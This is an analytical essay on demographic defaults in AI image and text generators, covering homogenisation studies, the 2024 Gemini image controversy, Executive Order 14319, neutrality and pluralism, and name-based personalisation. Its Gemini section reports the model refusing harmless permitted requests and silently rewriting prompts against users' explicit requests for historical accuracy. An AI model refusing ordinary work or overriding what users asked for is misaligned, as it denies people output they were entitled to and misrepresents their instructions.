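Text defaults can affect people's own writing. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each on their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept one by pressing a key.

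The software always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. Its suggestions made up about 53 per cent of the text in the Indian participants' pieces and 42 per cent in the Americans'. The average similarity in meaning between an Indian and an American piece, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them.

Both groups' writing changed, but the Indian writers' changed more. When only the Indian writers had AI suggestions, the similarity between the two groups increased nearly twice as much, relative to the spread of scores, as when only the American writers had them. Writing also became more alike within each country, so part of the effect was general homogenisation.

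The suggestions changed how people wrote as well as which subjects they chose. Indians writing about the festival of Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. With suggestions, they wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. In the emails, which had no obvious cultural subject, a simple classifier could identify the writer's country 83 per cent of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 60 per cent when they wrote with them. Corrected grammar did not explain the change.

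The evidence that suggestions changed what people chose to write about is much weaker. Sushi appeared in three Indian pieces written with suggestions and none written without them, while the share who chose Christmas rose only from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent. The main similarity result is also less certain than its significance level implies, because the test treated almost 7,000 pairs of pieces as independent, although only 118 people wrote them. Still, this experiment is the closest of these to everyday use, since participants were doing an ordinary task and could ignore the AI.

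### What people outside the default report

Leaving someone out may be a harm even if it changes no viewer's beliefs, though researchers differ on this. Sim and colleagues describe representational harm as an unfair depiction that affects what people believe about a group and, through those beliefs, the group's status. Researchers who conduct interview studies treat the experience of the people left out as evidence in its own right. The two best-known interview studies concern older image generators, and current generators may do better.

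For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. Participants proposed prompts about their own cultures and then discussed pictures from four generators. They said the models sometimes did not recognise the subject and sometimes repeated familiar tropes. The third failure they described, and the only one that is a default in the strict sense, was replacing the subject with a version from a more dominant culture.

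Participants objected that the pictures repeated an outsider's view they already knew from other media. They did not expect one correct picture of something as varied as a South Asian family. Qadri and colleagues caution that the participants all spoke English and were probably mostly urban and upper-class, so the study may have missed people whom the models depict even less well.

Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed users of Stable Diffusion for *I don't see myself represented here at all*. Prompts for a person from a particular country produced mostly male faces, and women said they did not see themselves in the results. Ghosh and colleagues point out that most of their interviewees were women, which made this complaint more likely. They also report comments about stereotyping, disparagement and dehumanisation.

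Studies like these can show what a complaint is and why it matters to the person making it, but not how common it is. Participants in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* also often preferred images that felt relatable or looked good over more accurate ones.

### What correction costs the developer

There is good evidence that developers can fix skewed defaults cheaply, as measured by simple counts of faces. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for 10,000 pictures of "a person", 47 per cent of the faces were white, 5 per cent Indian and 3 per cent Asian. They trained twelve variants of the model, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and had the software choose a variant at random for each picture. This made the racial groups almost equal and the genders equal. It also evened out the results for words such as "intelligent" and "criminal",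 which were not used in the training.

If three university researchers can do this, any large developer can manage the engineering. But a correction can also make some outputs less accurate or less welcome. Evening out how a writing assistant describes a festival is also harder, because there is no short list of categories to draw from at random.

Supporters disagree about how much such fixes achieve. According to the Stanford HAI brief, stereotypes persisted in Stable Diffusion despite attempts to reduce them, and technical fixes are not enough on their own. Bianchi and colleagues want policymakers to support research into how biased images cause real-world harm.

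### "Users can just ask"

Users can often get a different picture by adding a few words to the prompt, as critics of correcting defaults point out, but sometimes it is harder. In *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Groote and Riccio (2026) watched ten artists try this with Stable Diffusion 3. One wanted an AI researcher who didn't look like a white woman in an advertisement, and her prompt grew from five words to 32. Some artists found that naming a nationality introduced a new stereotype.

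These sessions probably overstate the usual difficulty. De Groote and Riccio asked each artist for a subject that they expected the model to get wrong, and the website made a new picture after every change to the prompt. A generator that can edit an existing picture would have saved some of the work.

Users can't always ask for something different, however. Agarwal and colleagues note that writing assistants built into other software don't let users describe their culture to the model. GPT-4o adapted once a text contained Indian details, but by then the writer had seen several Western suggestions. People who see an AI-generated advertisement also had no say in its prompt.

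Skewed defaults also affect who has to ask for a different picture. Suppose nine pictures in ten show people from one group, nine users in ten belong to that group, and everyone wants a picture of someone from their own group. On the first attempt, members of the larger group succeed 90 per cent of the time and everyone else 10 per cent, which averages 82 per cent. If the developer switches to an equal split, everyone succeeds half the time. The equal split spreads the work of asking again evenly, but in this example it also increases the total. Supporters can defend that as fair, but they cannot also claim that it saves users effort overall.

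### Small and brief effects

The other common objection is that the effects found in experiments are too small or brief to matter. The measured changes are modest, and the experiments with AI-generated pictures tested people straight after they had seen them. Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts, but argue that even a temporary one could matter when so many people use these systems.

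Repetition might make the effects larger. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged the direction of moving dots and then saw a biased algorithm's answers. Their own judgements became more biased over time. The task had nothing to do with race or gender, though, and the experiment lasted a single session. Sim and colleagues found that people who often use image generators hold more sexist views on average, but those people may have held such views before using them.

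Sim and colleagues suggest that stereotyped pictures had no effect in their study because participants already held the stereotype, so a few more examples added little. If so, stereotyped defaults would do little further harm to adults who have absorbed the same message elsewhere, and the main reason to change them would be the possible benefit of unexpected pictures. The evidence for that benefit is inconsistent, and it comes from pictures that reverse the stereotype, which goes further than balancing the defaults. Glickman and Sharot point out that children may be easier to influence, but all of these experiments tested adults.

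## The case that correcting them is itself a distortion

Critics of correction argue that a developer who changes a default replaces one distortion with another. They often run four arguments together:

- Accuracy: the corrected output misstates how things are or were.
- Fidelity: the developer changes the user's request without consent.
- Equal treatment: the developer handles some groups by different rules from others.
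- Legitimacy: a few companies set social targets for everyone who uses their systems.

These arguments can conflict. A system that varied the soldiers' race in every picture of a historical army would treat all groups alike but depict most of the armies inaccurately. Someone who objects to companies setting social targets will object even when the resulting pictures are accurate. Much of the debate refers to one product, so it helps to know what that product did.

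### What Gemini drew in February 2024

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Later that month, a former Google employee complained on X that Gemini hardly ever drew white people, even for requests such as "a Swedish woman". Other users then tried historical subjects. Robertson collected results for the technology site The Verge in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*.

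| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| "an American woman" | Almost only people of colour in the former employee's results; Robertson's own included two women who looked white |
| "a German soldier from 1943" | Apparently a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman; a refusal on a desktop computer |
| "a US senator from the 1800s" | Apparently three women of colour and an Asian American man |
| "the Founding Fathers" | Mostly people of colour, according to some users; almost entirely white men when Robertson tried on 21 February |
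| "an American president from the 1800s" | A refusal |

At least one user explicitly asked for accuracy. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) shows results for "a historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king", and Gizmodo lists a Black medieval British king among the pictures that went viral.

Google said on 21 February that it was generally good for Gemini to show a wide range of people, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". The next day it stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics included Elon Musk, who called the company "woke".

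Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, attributed the episode to two failures in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (23 February 2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want just one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

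He did not say how the tuning worked. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* attributes the results to prompt revision, which OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 already used. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* treats this explanation as likely but unconfirmed, and describes such fixes as "extremely brittle".

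Six months later, on 28 August, Google announced that Gemini would again generate pictures of people, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google's *New in Gemini* says that paying subscribers got the feature first, in English, with a new model called Imagen 3. The company said it had improved its tests and had people try to provoke bad results, but it did not explain how Gemini would now choose someone's race or gender. A later Google model still had a strong default, since Balestri found that it drew mostly light-skinned young women.

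### Accuracy

The Gemini episode strongly supports the accuracy argument for historical subjects. The first woman to serve in the US Senate did so in 1922, and she was white, so pictures of women of colour as nineteenth-century senators hide the fact that the Senate then had no women. Robertson observes that such pictures erase a real history of discrimination, which gives supporters of correction as much reason to object as anyone.

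Some writers question whether historical inaccuracy matters in itself. Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google’s Racially Diverse Nazis*, asks whether there is any right way to generate fake images of Nazis. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, mention *Hamilton*, the acclaimed Broadway musical in which people of colour play the Founding Fathers. But a theatre audience knows the casting is deliberate, whereas a pupil who asks for a picture of the old Senate for a school project may take the result as factual, even though the people in it are invented.

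Some critics extend the argument to the present. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?* describes diversity as important "insofar as it reflects reality accurately". By that standard, pictures of American doctors should match the demographics of the profession. Conitzer and Leben note in a 2024 article for Oxford University's AI ethics institute that about 6 per cent of US doctors are Black, compared with 14 per cent of the population. If a developer gave five racial groups equal shares, 20 per cent of the doctors shown would be Black. Viewers might then overestimate the real share, as the experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues suggests.

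The argument is weaker for a single picture or a small set. One picture of a Black doctor is not inaccurate, because there are Black doctors. If a generator drew Black doctors at their true rate of 6 per cent, about 78 in every 100 sets of four pictures would contain none. No set of four can match the make-up of the profession, so accuracy alone cannot determine who should appear in the set.

When a prompt asks only for "a person", accuracy is a reason against the uncorrected default. The prompt names no job, country or period, so the pictures can only be compared with everyone alive, and most people are not light-skinned young adults. An inaccurate picture of the Founding Fathers therefore does not show that it is wrong to vary pictures of "a person". Several critics of Gemini accepted this at the time. One person who posted the pictures of German soldiers wrote that showing diversity is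 good in certain cases. Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, condemned the historical pictures but could understand Google's approach for "theoretical scenarios".

Margaret Mitchell founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team and says the company later fired her. She argues in Time that Google correctly anticipated the risk of showing too many white people, but was wrong to take a "one size fits all" approach instead of working out whether each user wanted a historical picture or a varied one. Dave Willner, who used to run trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work.

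Critics can reply that this difficulty supports their case. If a company cannot reliably tell a historical request from an open one, its correction will introduce errors the original model would not have made. How often that happens has to be measured, and *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) proposes a benchmark for both too much variety and too little.

### Fidelity

The fidelity argument applies even when nothing in the picture is false. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a developer who asked DALL·E 3 for a child named Kate cooking with friends. The revised prompt specified Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern children, and the developer asked whether ethnicity could stay unspecified. Another user making a storyboard found that a character's ethnicity changed between pictures, which is a practical problem whatever one thinks of diversity. These are individual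 complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is.

To test hidden prompt rewriting, Shaw and colleagues asked 29 students in a laboratory study to make a collage of ten pictures about a subject involving people, such as "a gun owner" or "World War II". Each student began with an ordinary image generator and then tried three others in varying order. One of the three silently rewrote prompts using an instruction, reportedly leaked from DALL·E, to specify a descent and gender for every person.

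Students felt less in control with the rewriting version than with the ordinary one, but did not rate it as significantly less appropriate. They rejected some of its pictures as inaccurate, including some of the Chinese Communist Revolution that looked to one student as if modern people had been "slapped into the wrong time period". Some students also rejected pictures from other versions for sticking too closely to the facts.

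The most successful version searched Wikipedia for disputes about the subject, offered several interpretations with reasons, and let the student choose. One student who had pictured white men signing the Declaration of Independence saw a suggestion based on Haiti's declaration and realised they had assumed the American one. Students gave diversity as a reason for adding a picture 48 per cent of the time with this version, compared with 28 per cent with the hidden rewriting. The task probably helped, because students had to cover every relevant aspect of their subject. Someone who needs one picture for a slide may not want to read five interpretations first.

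The Gemini case supports the fidelity argument when users specified what they wanted. A user who asks for a historically accurate king has given an instruction, and Raghavan accepted that Google should have followed it. The argument is much weaker when the prompt is only "a person". Any image of a person has to show a particular appearance, so even an unaltered prompt produces details the user didn't request. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's first demographic correction, for DALL·E 2 in 2022, applied to requests that left race or gender unspecified.

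A critic might still object to any hidden change because it makes a tool harder to learn. Popular AI cites a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target pictures, and automatic prompt revision removed 58 per cent of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2. That figure covers all kinds of rewriting, and adding demographic details alone could do much less harm. Participants also knew exactly what the result should look like, which is when unrequested details do the most damage.

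### Equal treatment

Critics accuse Gemini of treating racial groups unequally in two ways. They say it varied groups that had been white while leaving other groups uniform, and that it refused requests to draw white people while drawing others. Douthat (2024), in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, repeats users' reports of such refusals. A newspaper column excerpted by OODA Loop complains that Gemini's insistence on diversity "ran in only one direction", because it would draw female popes yet still draw groups made up entirely of people of colour.

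*The Gemini Incident Continues*, a blog post from the following week, gives a more specific example. Gemini refused to draw a white drill rapper, on the grounds that drill has its roots in specific communities, but drew a female drill rapper with a gun. According to the post, it is unfair for a generator to draw only some people, whereas one that refused to draw anyone would merely be useless.

The evidence for unequal treatment is mainly screenshots. A proper test would send Gemini pairs of requests that differ only in the group named, repeat each many times and count the refusals. There are enough reports to make a real difference in treatment likely, but they can't show that Google intended it. Raghavan wrote that the company did not want Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group. The blog post calls his explanation disingenuous because it does not account for how the refusals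 came about or how Google missed them.

If a model draws white people nearly every time a prompt leaves race open, supporters of correction can reasonably say that making other people more common responds to an existing imbalance, and that developers don't need a matching step for white people. This argument does not excuse refusing "a white veterinarian" while drawing "a Black teacher", because both prompts specify race.

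A stricter version of the argument is that a model should ignore group membership altogether. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this leads to errors like Gemini's. They found that a model that never distinguished between groups would get a perfect score on 32 of 37 existing fairness tests for language models. Yet the US military draft applies only to men, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

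Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of multiple-choice questions and tested ten language models on them in late 2024. In half the questions, the right answer treats two groups differently. The score is the share of these that a model gets right, and guessing would give about 0.33. Two models that scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests rarely reached 0.75 on the new questions. When the researchers added instructions meant to reduce bias, such as a request not to rely on stereotypes, scores fell in nearly every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after the instruction it answered that neither sex was.

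Half of the question sets concern facts and half concern values, such as who may wear a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Critics of correction would dispute some of the value answers, so the factual sets are better evidence here. They show that instructing a model to treat everyone the same can make it less accurate. The opposite instruction didn't solve the problem either, because models told to distinguish between groups also did so where they shouldn't. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may be able to tell when a distinction is appropriate, but that they replace a hard question about fairness with an easier one.

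Anyone who makes both the accuracy and equal-treatment arguments therefore needs a moderate version of the equal-treatment one. If developers apply the same standard to every group, by following the request and its historical setting, the results for Vikings and Zulu warriors can still look different.

### Legitimacy

The legitimacy argument is about who gets to correct the defaults. Thompson writes in Stratechery that Google's long dominance of search led it to believe it had an obligation to tell users what to think. He says he tries to avoid politics, and he accepts that Google and OpenAI may give their models any viewpoint they like. His remedy is competition, including open-source models that no single company controls. Douthat, a conservative, thinks the danger depends on how powerful AI becomes. In his view, people can laugh at a bad chatbot and leave if chatbots remain a better kind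 of search engine, but companies' judgement matters much more if they are building something far more capable.

Shaw and colleagues think image generators should address diversity, but they criticise Google for imposing an "opaque" standard on users. People sincerely disagree about how to picture a nation's founders or a migrant. To Shaw and colleagues, a company seems patronising when it settles the matter by quietly altering prompts.

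OpenAI offers a clearer example than Google of a company setting a target, because its wording is known. In December 2023, Leben got ChatGPT to reveal its instructions for DALL·E, which determined who appeared in pictures for a very large number of users. They told the model to use all possible descents with "EQUAL probability" and gave six examples: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. The list was carelessly written. Taken literally, it would make a third of people white, because it includes both Caucasian and White, and it would leave out East Asians. Conitzer and Leben report that the rule was gone a month later and that they don't know why.

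The Gemini case gives this argument mixed support. One company's settings affected everyone who used its product, and Google explained them only after users had posted the results. But public criticism made Google withdraw the feature within days, which suggests that companies can't impose an unpopular target for long if people can see it, though a subtle one might last longer.

The main reply is that developers still influence who appears when they leave a default alone, because they choose the training pictures, the raters and the guidance scale. mathbabe's *Google's mistake with Gemini* (2024) explains how even a good intention can skew a dataset. Companies that care about privacy collect faces only from people who consent, often their own employees, who in technology firms are disproportionately white men. Platformer quotes the journalist John Herrman on an early version of Midjourney.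 Its developers had trained it on a lot of fan art and hobbyist illustration, so a request for "a woman" tended to produce a pouting, slightly sexualised white one. Conitzer and Leben add that without any correction, the share of doctors shown as Black could fall below the real 6 per cent.

Critics can answer that an unintended skew is different from a chosen target. Nobody at Midjourney set out to decide what women look like, whereas OpenAI wrote down the probabilities it wanted. This distinction is fair when the developer doesn't know about the skew. But if the company releases the model after audits have identified the skew, keeping the default is a decision too, and the legitimacy argument gives no reason to prefer the uncorrected model. It is still a good argument for publishing the instructions and letting users change them. Conitzer and Leben favour that kind of openness while accepting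 that some correction may be right.

### Executive Order 14319

The US government adopted much of the critics' case in July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a "pervasive and destructive" ideology and says that in AI it includes distorting facts about race or sex, discriminating on either basis, and "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

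Two of the order's three examples involve pictures. In one, a model changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Founding Fathers or the Pope when asked for images of them. In the other, a model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. The order doesn't name Google, but both examples match complaints about Gemini. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* links to a story about the second.

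Federal agencies may buy only language models that developers have built according to two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: models must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

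The first principle addresses the accuracy argument and fits the historical pictures well. The second covers both fidelity and legitimacy, because it permits a judgement that the user asked for or can find out about. The definition of DEI causes difficulty because it does not distinguish between changing the race of a pope and varying who appears when the prompt is "a person". A correction that makes pictures of people look more like the world's population manipulates representation in the plain sense of the words, yet it may make the pictures more accurate.

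The order also raises a legitimacy problem. It restricts only what the government buys, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate private products. But federal contracts are valuable, and a company that loses one for breaking the rules may have to pay to shut the system down. Developers who don't want to maintain separate versions would have a reason to apply the government's view of neutrality to all users. People who object to Google setting social targets could object to a president doing so for the same reason.

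In practice the restriction may be looser than the preamble suggests. The order directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A company that openly instructs its model to vary the people it depicts when a prompt doesn't describe them could argue that it complies. Although Gemini's pictures are the order's leading example, the order itself applies the two principles only to models that generate language, not to standalone image generators. It leaves the question of when agencies should extend them to other kinds of model to later guidance.

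## The case that no single default can be neutral

One view is that no output can be neutral. A picture of "a person" has to show someone, so developers affect who that is whether or not they adjust the model. Supporters and critics of correction often argue as if a neutral output existed. Many supporters take it to be a balanced mix of people, while many critics take it to be whatever the model produces when developers leave it alone.

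### Why neutrality is out of reach

The fullest version of this argument concerns politics. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give several reasons why no AI system can achieve it:

- There is no neutral midpoint, because a moderate view is also a political position.
- Taking no position tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
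- Neutrality itself relies on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares.
- Nobody can fully check for it, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden.
- People with their own biases write the training data and rate the outputs.
- Outputs vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give one-sided answers.

Most of this also applies to pictures of people. Leaving a model alone helps the groups most common in its training pictures. The point about averages is even stronger for pictures than for political answers, because a written answer can describe both sides of a dispute but a single picture of one person can't be balanced.

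The comparison with politics is weaker in one respect, because a moderate tax policy is a claim about what taxes should be, while a picture of a white man is not a claim about white men. A default can therefore be arbitrary without being partisan, and critics of correction can argue that it becomes partisan only when a developer changes it to promote a social aim.

Fisher and colleagues also accept that neutrality in the reasons for a decision may be possible, at least for people who share values such as tolerance. If a developer chose faces by a lottery among everyone alive, the reason for the rule would not rank any group above another, but the results would still favour people from populous countries. The argument that neutrality is impossible is therefore more convincing about outcomes than about reasons.

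An experiment with film recommendations suggests how an apparently neutral output can suit one group. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five fairly small open models pairs of conversations that ended with the same request for five films. One conversation in each pair contained hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as foods and hobbies, and the other contained none. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was white had no measurable effect on any of them.

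The models may already have treated an unknown user as white, or the hints for white users may have been weaker because fewer foods and hobbies point clearly to a white person. Hints that the user was an adult also had no measurable effect on three of the models. This could mean that those models already treated an unknown user as an adult, but these hints may also have been weaker.

### Approximating neutrality

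Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality, and they propose eight ways to do so. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They devised these methods for political questions, but each has a counterpart for pictures of people.

| Method | Example for pictures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Draw no people at all | Frustrates users |
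| Avoidance | Draw an empty surgery for "a doctor" | May not be what the user needed |
| Reasonable pluralism | Return several different doctors | Too much to look through |
| Output transparency | Add a note that the model chose the doctor's race | The picture can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | Give every user the same mix of doctors | Ignores what individual users want |
| Reflective neutrality | Fit the doctor to the user | May reinforce the user's biases |
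| System transparency | Publish the shares of each group | The skew remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Have many generators with different defaults | Users must know how they differ |

In Fisher and colleagues' comparison of the methods, uniform neutrality does well on fairness and badly on user control, while reflective neutrality does the reverse. A developer who wants both fairness and user control has to decide which kind of neutrality to use for which requests.

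The last method resembles Thompson's remedy of competition between companies. The image generators that Wei and colleagues compared already provide some of this diversity for gender and race, but almost none for age.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Another alternative to a neutral default is to ask how a model can serve people who want different things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism for this purpose.

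**Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers to a request. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An image generator that took this approach might respond to "a wedding" with a set of images including a church wedding, a Hindu ceremony and a couple at a register office.

**Steerable pluralism** means that a model can faithfully reflect an attribute or perspective when someone specifies it. If someone asked for a story about a family dinner in Lagos, the model would write one with names, food and conversation that are believable for the city.

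**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If one in ten Norwegians asked to "write a story" would write about fishing, a model matched to Norwegians would do so in about one run in ten.

Under this last definition, a model should match the answers people in a population would give, which can differ from who those people are. If most of them would draw a man when asked for a surgeon, the model should usually draw a man too, even if half the surgeons in their country are women. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that such a model repeats common answers more often, even when they are harmful.

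None of the three removes the need to choose. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. That may be manageable for a question about tax, but a picture of any living person is a reasonable response to the prompt "a person", so a set of four or ten pictures leaves out nearly everyone. The approach suits text better. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined a main model with several community-specific ones.

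Steerable pluralism helps only when the model has an attribute to steer by. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives personalisation and adapting a model to a culture as examples. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by an attribute as broad as nationality may hide differences among the people it is meant to represent.

The difficulty with distributional pluralism is choosing which population a model should match. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose answers a general product like ChatGPT should match, and leave the question open. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to have built a pluralistic model should state whose judgements define success. By that standard, a developer's claim that a generator is "representative" can't be tested until the developer names the population.

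### Fitting the default to the user

If no default suits everyone, a system could have several and give each user the one most likely to suit them. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, use the example of "a breakfast plate", which brings different food to mind in different countries. A standard image generator tends to draw a generic breakfast, and it can't do much better without knowing something about the user.

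The possible gain is large. In the earlier example, nine in ten users belong to one group, and everyone wants a picture of someone from their own group. Suppose a model guesses each user's group correctly four times in five, whichever group it is.

| Default | Larger group satisfied at first attempt | Smaller group satisfied | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine pictures in ten show the larger group | 90% | 10% | 82% |
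| Equal split | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fitted to the user, with 80% correct guesses | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the model's guesses are equally good for both groups, the fitted default satisfies almost as many users as the skewed one and treats the two groups equally. If the model nearly always guesses the larger group, the fitted default produces nearly the same results as the skewed one.

A developer could adapt the default to the language of the prompt, the user's location or an identity the user has stated. Stated identity is the most reliable, although models may still not adapt well to it. Language is a rougher guide, because a prompt in Spanish may come from Mexico, Spain or Texas. Location is misleading for travellers and recent migrants.

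Even a correct guess about the user's identity can produce the wrong picture, because that identity is at best weak evidence about the audience. The example depends on people wanting to see their own group, but a Norwegian charity worker making a leaflet for readers in Ghana does not need pictures of Norwegians. Fisher and colleagues add that a system fitted to its users may reduce their exposure to other perspectives.

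### Guessing who the user is from a name

Many users never state their identity, but a chatbot may know their first name. ChatGPT had access to it in about 15 per cent of chats at the time of *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which tested how OpenAI's models responded to users' names. The researchers had the models answer 1.1 million real ChatGPT requests as if the users had different names, and another model compared the answers.

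Stories written for female and male names differed slightly. In 52.7 per cent of comparisons, the rating model picked the story written for a woman's name as the one more likely to use female pronouns for the main character, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. It also rated stories for women as showing more of the characters' emotions (52.1 per cent) and stories for men as slightly darker in tone (51.8 per cent).

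These differences are too small for any one user to notice. Eloundou and colleagues treat them as a proof of concept, because the rating model was oversensitive to some differences and often disagreed with human raters about them. It agreed with them much more closely on harmful gender stereotypes. Story writing produced the most stereotypes, with an average rate above 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1 per cent for the newer models. Across a random sample of requests, the rate was below 0.1 per cent for every model.

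If a woman named Ashley asks a chatbot for a story, a heroine could be a welcome touch or a stereotype. Eloundou and colleagues argue that adapting to demographics may make answers more useful on average, but that nobody can reliably tell a person's demographics from their name.

Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) show how such guesses go wrong in *Presumed Cultural Identity*. They told several models a user's first name, chosen from 900 names across 30 countries, and asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. Japanese and Korean names led to many more suggestions from Japan and Korea. For clothing questions, the share of answers leaning towards the name's culture rose from 0.1 per cent without a name to 5 per cent with one.

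Models also had trouble with names that several countries share. Pawar and colleagues asked them first to list the countries a name might come from, then to pick one. For 92.5 per cent of the Canadian names, the models listed Canada but picked another country, often the United States. The figure was 55 per cent for both Brazil and the United Kingdom.

These answers may well be good guesses. More people called James live in the United States than in Canada, so a model that has to choose one country will be right more often if it always chooses the United States. But it will then be wrong about every Canadian James. A model that makes the most probable guess for each user can have high average accuracy and still fail the smaller group almost every time. Fitting the default to the user was meant to fix this problem.

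### How much models infer in practice

Later studies differ on how much a user's identity affects a model's answers. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 changed their answers according to the user's ethnicity and gender in every application tested, including medical advice. Two larger or more detailed follow-ups found smaller effects.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled that a user was Black or white through a name, dialect, earlier conversation or direct statement. When the signal was a name, the answers barely differed between the two groups. The type of signal affected the answers more than the group did, so a test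 that uses only names may miss an effect that appears with dialect.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. The researchers added a question about what salary to ask for. Where average answers differed significantly between groups, the most different groups were about $360 apart. Answers after individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000, and the topic of the conversation predicted them better than the user's identity did.

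In the same study, the large Chinese model Kimi K2.6 predicted seven characteristics of the users. It did better than always choosing the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. It predicted "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often. A default based on these predictions would mostly give people outside the majority the same default as the majority.

These results do not show that name-guessing is harmless in stories and pictures. Tonneau and colleagues used questions that called for a yes, a no or a number, and the right answer did not depend on race or gender. A model has far more room to adapt a story. Artificial conversations full of stereotypical hints also produce clearer effects than real ones. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), such hints led models to infer users' demographics, and for some groups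 the inference persisted even after the user stated a different identity.

*Stereotype or Personalization?*, by Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, found racially stereotyped recommendations whether or not users revealed their identity deliberately, and argues that a chatbot should tell users when their identity affected its answer. That would let a user correct a bad guess. There is little evidence about how such guesses affect users over time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-term study of personalised models, instructed its models not to speculate about users and describes the effect of such guesses as an important gap.

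### Leaving the choice to the user

The other practical response is to let users choose, which avoids guessing. A system can ask a question, show a varied set of outputs or offer a setting.

Hahn and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that asks users questions before generating an image. A language model lists what the image might contain, with a probability and an importance score for each possibility. Given a request for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, it might assign a 9 per cent chance to American food and 35 per cent to a fork. The system then asks about something both uncertain and important, such as the cuisine, and offers a few answers to pick from. Users can also edit the list directly.

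More than 90 per cent of the participants in a user study expected such questions to help. People preferred the resulting pictures to those from an ordinary generator in over 80 per cent of 550 cases. This is good evidence that questions improve pictures, but the comparison leaves out the time spent answering them. The simulated user in the automated tests also had an exact picture in mind, and someone who would accept any reasonable picture of breakfast gains less from being asked.

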